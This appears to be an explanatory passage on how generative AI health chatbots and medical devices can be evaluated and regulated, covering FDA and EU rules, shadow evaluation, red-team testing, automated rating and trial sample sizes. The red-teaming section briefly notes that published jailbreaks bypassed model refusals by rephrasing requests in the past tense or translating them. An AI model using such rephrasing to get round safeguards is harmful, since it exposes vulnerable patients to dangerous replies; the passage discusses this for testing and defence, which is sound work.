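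The FDA's approach to evaluation before launch draws on how physicians qualify. Companies would start with benchmarks, which are standard tests, and run them on the finished product, not just its foundation model. Innolitics lists ten subjects for testing, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose during a long conversation and answers paraphrased questions consistently.

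Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods:

1. running the device on past patients' data;
2. shadow deployment, in which it works on live cases without affecting care;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' judgements of how it handled real cases;
5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Past data and shadow deployment don't show how patients respond to the device, and actors playing patients may describe symptoms more clearly than ill people would. The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study. The choice of method matters a great deal for devices that patients use without a clinician, because people in the Oxford trial did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone.

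The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearances, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests one version at one moment, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. This is a good reason to monitor systems that change, but monitoring detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous. About 120 dangerous conversations will occur in a year, and clinicians who review a random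 1% of all conversations will have only a 70% chance of seeing even one of them. Reviewing the riskiest conversations first would help if the software could identify them.

Changes to the foundation model complicate both kinds of evidence. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering responses ranging from internal records to approval before a change takes effect. Model developers could also file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite. The filing might reveal what had changed, but the device maker would still have to find out whether the change affected patients.

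### Patients before authorisation

A pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) already lets companies collect some evidence after launch instead of before. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that participating companies are exempt from certain premarket requirements while they collect real-world data through Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The FDA announced in July 2026 that it had selected Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors.

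MedTech Dive reports that Limbic, whose study of a clinical layer appeared earlier, is also taking part in the pilot, with an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. A generative therapy device can therefore reach patients this way before it meets the standards the advisory committee described. The data could show who uses the device, how often they stop and what goes wrong. Without a comparison group, it would be much harder to tell whether the device caused any improvement.

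*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper and still planned to develop a policy. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects formal policy to take months or years. It notes that the FDA approved its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them or the agency had issued guidance. Individual clearances such as UpDoc's may again shape practice before general rules do.

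### Equivalence and modification in Europe

The European Union defines equivalence more narrowly. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer may use another device's clinical data only if the two devices' technical, biological and clinical characteristics are so similar that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. Technical characteristics include software algorithms. Under EU guidance from 2020, assessors should compare the algorithms' working principles, purpose and clinical performance rather than their code.

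The manufacturer must also have sufficient access to the other device's data, whereas a US applicant can name a rival's product without seeing the studies behind it. A language model that writes advice would probably not qualify as equivalent to a script under the European rules, because it works on a different principle. UpDoc's dosing calculation would have a better chance, but the conversational interface would need separate evidence.

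Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance can be exempt, much as they are under a US change control plan.

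US law requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. If the charity's scripted bot were a regulated device, connecting a language model would probably trigger a review in both the US and Europe. But the FDA notes that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that it has not reviewed. No regulator checks whether the old evidence still applies to those apps.

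### Small steps away from the original

Each newly cleared device can serve as a predicate for the next, so differences can accumulate even if every comparison is reasonable. Suppose reviewers can't detect an increase in harm of less than 5%, and each new device is worse than its predicate by just that much. After $n$ clearances, the harm rate is

$$h_n = h_0 \times 1.05^n$$

After ten clearances it is 63% higher than at the start, although no reviewer has approved a noticeable increase. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process. It objected partly because many of the original predicates, which were on sale before the device law of 1976, had never been systematically reviewed for safety and effectiveness.

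A regulatory category can include devices quite different from those it was written for. UpDoc, an insulin app, legally falls under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function. A later company could name UpDoc as its predicate and argue that conversational data entry is no longer a new feature.

For chatbots, a single change can matter more than the total amount of change. A company might start with a script, then let a language model choose among the stored messages, then let it reword them, and finally let it write its own. The guarantee that patients see only approved sentences is lost once the model can reword messages, although this looks like a minor change from choosing them. Comparing each version with the original script, as well as with the previous version, would make this loss easier to notice.

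Testing everything again would also delay deployment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but delay can do harm. In the earlier withdrawal example, the generative bot's harm rate was 0.25 percentage points lower than the script's. On a helpline that sends 100,000 messages a year, delaying the generative bot by a year would mean 250 more cases of harm.

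That calculation assumes the new bot is better, which is what the disputed tests are meant to establish. The harm from delay is a stronger argument against retesting parts that haven't changed. A company that adds a voice interface to a proven dose calculator could test how often the interface correctly passes on the numbers patients say, without retesting the calculator.

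## How much new evidence is needed after a system becomes generative?

No regulator will tell the charity what to retest if its helpline counts as a wellness product. The charity has a sound trial of the 300 stored messages, but a language model now writes the replies. Repeating the whole trial would take months, and several quicker studies can come first. Chou and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder" in which offline tests screen ideas, pilots and live experiments assess the promising ones, and long comparisons with the old version measure lasting effects. They add that not every decision needs to go through every step.

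### Reading the new replies

The charity can begin with a shadow evaluation, in which the model drafts replies but callers still see only the script's. Clinicians sort the model's replies by type and count those unlike anything the script sent. In the earlier example, the harm rate was guaranteed to stay below 1.5% only if new types made up no more than about 0.3% of messages. To show this by the rule of three, clinicians would have to read 1,000 replies, each to a different caller, and find none of a new type.

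The same replies can be compared with the script's. Suppose both bots answer the same 1,000 callers' messages, and clinicians object to both replies for 20 messages, to only the script's for 30 and to only the model's for 10. If the bots were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. If each bot had instead answered a separate set of 1,000 messages, with the same totals of 50 and 30 objections, a difference at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. Pairing gives stronger evidence because both bots face the same easy and difficult messages.

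### Trying to make the model fail

Ordinary callers may seldom send the messages most likely to provoke a bad reply. In red-team testing, people try to provoke one deliberately, often with a standard list of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from such tests:

- Statistical sufficiency: there are enough tests to tell a real difference from chance.
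- Distributional validity: the prompts represent what users send.
- Structural generalisation: the model avoids the harm itself, not just the wordings in the test.

Kaur checked eight widely used test suites against the first condition. If a new model halved a harm rate of 1%, the suites' chance of detecting the improvement, known as their power, would range from 15% to 59%. Showing that one model's harm rate is below a given level is easier. By the rule of three, about 300 tests with no failures put the rate below 1%, and seven of the eight suites are long enough for that. Putting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, more than any suite contains. These figures depend on assumed harm rates and the number of items. They don't rank the suites' quality, and one suite measures needless refusals instead of harm.

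On the second condition, Kaur found that prompts in two popular suites resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The suites might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. On the third condition, published attacks have got past models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. The charity should therefore test many phrasings of each danger, including misspelt ones.

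Skilled testers can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list. Suppose a team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against dangerous models and 10% of its campaigns against acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1) = 1/9$. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if dangerous models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. The charity can estimate the 90% by having the team attack a deliberately faulty copy of its bot. Without that check, a failed campaign might just mean the testers weren't skilled enough.

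### Combining human and automated ratings

Clinicians can't read every reply. A second language model can rate them cheaply, but it may disagree with clinicians. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two kinds of rating, using the same idea as the doubly robust estimator for trials:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{target}} \hat{\mu}(w_i, \hat{y}_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{source}} \hat{\alpha}_j \bigl(y_j - \hat{\mu}(w_j, \hat{y}_j)\bigr)$$

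Here $w$ describes the rater and the reply, $y$ is the person's rating, and $\hat{y}$ is the rating from a language model told to imitate such a person. The function $\hat{\mu}$ predicts human ratings. The weight $\hat{\alpha}$ makes the rated replies resemble the target's and is zero if the person gave no rating. As with trials, the second sum corrects the predictions in the first, so in large samples either good predictions or good weights are enough for an accurate estimate.

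As with trials, similar people must rate the same reply alike in source and target, and the source must include the kinds of raters and replies found in the target. Every kind of reply must have had some chance of being rated. Once analysts account for who the person is and what the reply contains, whether someone finishes a rating must not depend on the rating itself. The method can therefore estimate how clinicians would rate a new mix of familiar replies, but not a new type of reply.

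Guerdan and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on conversations from two public collections, PRISM and DICES. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average:

| | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier way of combining them | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| The new method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

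The new method did much better than its rivals. But the ratings treated as human for PRISM came from GPT-5, and on DICES, where people did the rating, the intervals were still too narrow. An average rating can also be good when a few replies are dangerous, so the charity would need to read the worst-rated replies separately.

### Testing only the new messages

Ratings don't show what happens to callers. The charity could find out by randomly assigning callers to one of the two bots, but if most replies are of familiar types, most of that trial would retest what the charity already knows.

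Suppose 1% of the model's replies are of a new type, and harm follows 10% of those but 1% of all others. If each caller gets one reply, the harm rate is 1.09% with the model and 1% with the script. Detecting a difference this small would take about 200,000 callers per arm.

The charity could instead randomise only when the model is about to send a reply of the new type. Half of these callers would get that reply and half would get a stored message. The comparison would then be between 10% and 1%, so 97 callers per arm would be enough. The model is about to send such a reply once in every 100 conversations, so the study would need about 19,400 conversations, but only 97 people would receive the new type of reply.

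This design is ethical only for replies that clinicians already consider acceptable. If they think a reply is dangerous, the charity should block it rather than test it. The design also provides little evidence about the new system as a whole, because a bot that writes its own replies may change how long people stay and what they ask.

### Randomising callers between versions

A trial of the whole system covers those changes. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

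$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 controls false alarms and the 0.84 controls missed differences. For a harm that befalls 1% of callers with one version and 0.5% with the other,

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.0099 + 0.004975}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}670$$

The squared difference in the denominator makes small differences expensive:

| Comparison | Rates | Callers per arm |
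|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking, bot or leaflet | 15% and 25% | 250 |
| Heavy drinking, generative bot or script | 12% and 15% | 2,030 |
| Harm, generative bot or script | 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 |
| Harm, rates from the withdrawal example | 1.10% and 1.35% | 30,400 |
| Harm, generative bot or script | 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 |

The charity may only want to know that the new bot isn't much worse. A small trial that finds no difference wouldn't show this. If both bots harm 1% of callers, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point takes about 4,900 callers per arm with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and ruling out a tenth of a point takes about 122,000.

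*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for novel causal claims about AI. That threshold would raise the required sample from 4,670 callers to about 7,900. However, the guidelines permit a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Testing whether the effect differs between teenagers and adults takes roughly four times the sample needed for the main effect.

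Other guidelines concern faults that larger samples can't fix. The two bots should look identical on screen, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a better interface for the effect of better replies. Researchers should also check whether people in the script group are using other chatbots, because that would hide a difference between the versions. The guidelines draw on established practice in medicine and psychology, but nobody has tested whether following this set improves studies of AI.

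Some researchers reject this emphasis on power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run of a study of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. It concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies, because regulators and designers don't use them for a single go/no-go decision, and it recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such a description would help the charity understand why callers came to harm. But the charity does face a go/no-go decision about generated replies, and a description of 30 callers can't show whether a harm rate has doubled.

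### Settling for the sign of an effect

A weaker claim can need much less evidence. If the generative bot's benefit over the leaflet is ten percentage points, about 250 callers per arm would usually be enough to show that the bot is better. Estimating that benefit to within two points either way would take about 3,000 per arm.

The same distinction matters when researchers apply a result to new conditions. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) ask researchers to check people, treatments, outcomes and contexts separately. People differ within a trial, so researchers may be able to adjust for those differences. But a feature of the context is the same for everyone in the trial. If staff read every transcript, for example, the data can't show what happens when nobody does. A new reply engine changes the treatment. Egami and Hartman see no general way to adjust the size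 of an effect for a changed treatment after a trial without very strong assumptions, such as that both versions have the same average effect.

Carrying over the sign requires only what they call the range assumption. Researchers deliberately vary the conditions of their study, obtain effects $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$, and assume that the target effect $\delta^*$ lies somewhere among them:

$$\min_k \delta_k \le \delta^* \le \max_k \delta_k$$

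If the bot's benefits in four conditions are 3, 5, 9 and 12 points, and we assume the target benefit falls within that range, then it is positive but could be anywhere from 3 to 12 points. The assumption can fail if the next model differs from every build the charity tested.

In practice the researchers have estimates, each with a p-value. If all $K$ are significant in the same direction, Egami and Hartman show that no correction for multiple tests is needed. Otherwise, the researchers can ask how many conditions show the effect. They sort the one-sided p-values from smallest to largest and calculate

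$$\tilde{p}_{(r)} = \max\bigl\{\tilde{p}_{(r-1)},\; (K - r + 1)\, p_{(r)}\bigr\}, \qquad \tilde{p}_{(0)} = 0$$

which tests whether the effect has the predicted sign in at least $r$ conditions. Suppose the charity tests two builds of its bot on adults and on teenagers, and gets p-values of 0.002, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.200. The corrected values are 0.008, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.200. The bot therefore appears to help in at least three of the four conditions, but the charity can't yet claim that it would help in a new one, which might resemble the fourth.

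Egami and Hartman applied the test to four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on how voters credit or blame a government for economic news. For opposition supporters, 11 of 12 estimates supported the theory after correction, compared with 8 of 12 for government supporters. Many researchers could run this test on data they already have. In one leading political science journal, over 80% of experiments from 2015 to 2019 varied at least one of the four dimensions, but only 11% formally analysed external validity.

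Sometimes several features change at once. Suppose the charity finds a benefit of 10 points for the old helpline and 16 for a new one with both generated replies and nightly reminders. It now wants to drop the reminders. If the two effects are additive, they total 6 points, but the charity can't tell from these data how much each contributes. If it assumes that neither change raises or lowers the benefit by more than 5 points, generated replies alone add between 1 and 5 points. Under these assumptions, the charity knows that generated replies help, but recruiting more callers for the same two versions wouldn't narrow the range.

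Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, develop this method for trials in several places. They use studies of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but six countries give at most five independent comparisons, and their model has nine terms describing lending conditions. They recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the answer.

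### When the model changes before the trial ends

If 1,000 new people contact the helpline each month, recruiting 9,340 people for a trial will take more than nine months. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model. The Woebot trial, published in 2025, mainly tested a model from 2022. Critics can fairly ask why anyone should run a trial of a model that will be obsolete when the results arrive.

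One response is for the charity to keep using the model version it tested, so that the trial remains relevant. But the charity then misses improvements, such as better recognition of withdrawal, and the supplier may discontinue the old version. Keeping the same version works best if the charity can run its own copy.

Another option is to randomise over versions. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) separates the conditions of a study into fixed factors, which stay the same, and random factors, which the researchers want to generalise over. If the version is a random factor, each caller gets a version drawn at random from a pool, and the result applies to the whole pool. The number of versions tested then limits how strong the conclusion can be, however many callers take part. If five randomly drawn versions all prove beneficial, up to 45% of the pool could still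 be harmful, because five draws from such a pool would all be beneficial about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The result also may not hold for next year's model, which isn't a random draw from this year's pool.

The charity can also limit its claim. The trial guidelines include a template for stating the population, version, comparison, outcome and period the claim covers, and that anything beyond them needs more evidence. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", which also specifies what an institution must do when the evidence falls short, such as collecting more, dropping the claim or permitting a narrower use. For example, the charity might let the model discuss goals and routines but use stored messages to respond to possible withdrawal symptoms.

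The charity has to keep monitoring the bot after launch, whichever reply it chooses. Chou and colleagues recommend releasing a new version gradually, so that fewer people encounter a fault before anyone notices it. Keeping a random 5% of callers on the script would help to distinguish a change in the bot from a change in who is calling. But repeated checks raise the risk of false alarms: if the charity checks the accumulating data ten times, each with an ordinary 5% test, it will get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Chou and colleagues therefore suggest anytime-valid methods, which keep the error rate at its stated level however often the charity checks. These methods need more data to detect the same difference, so clinicians will still have to read transcripts to find the rarest harms.
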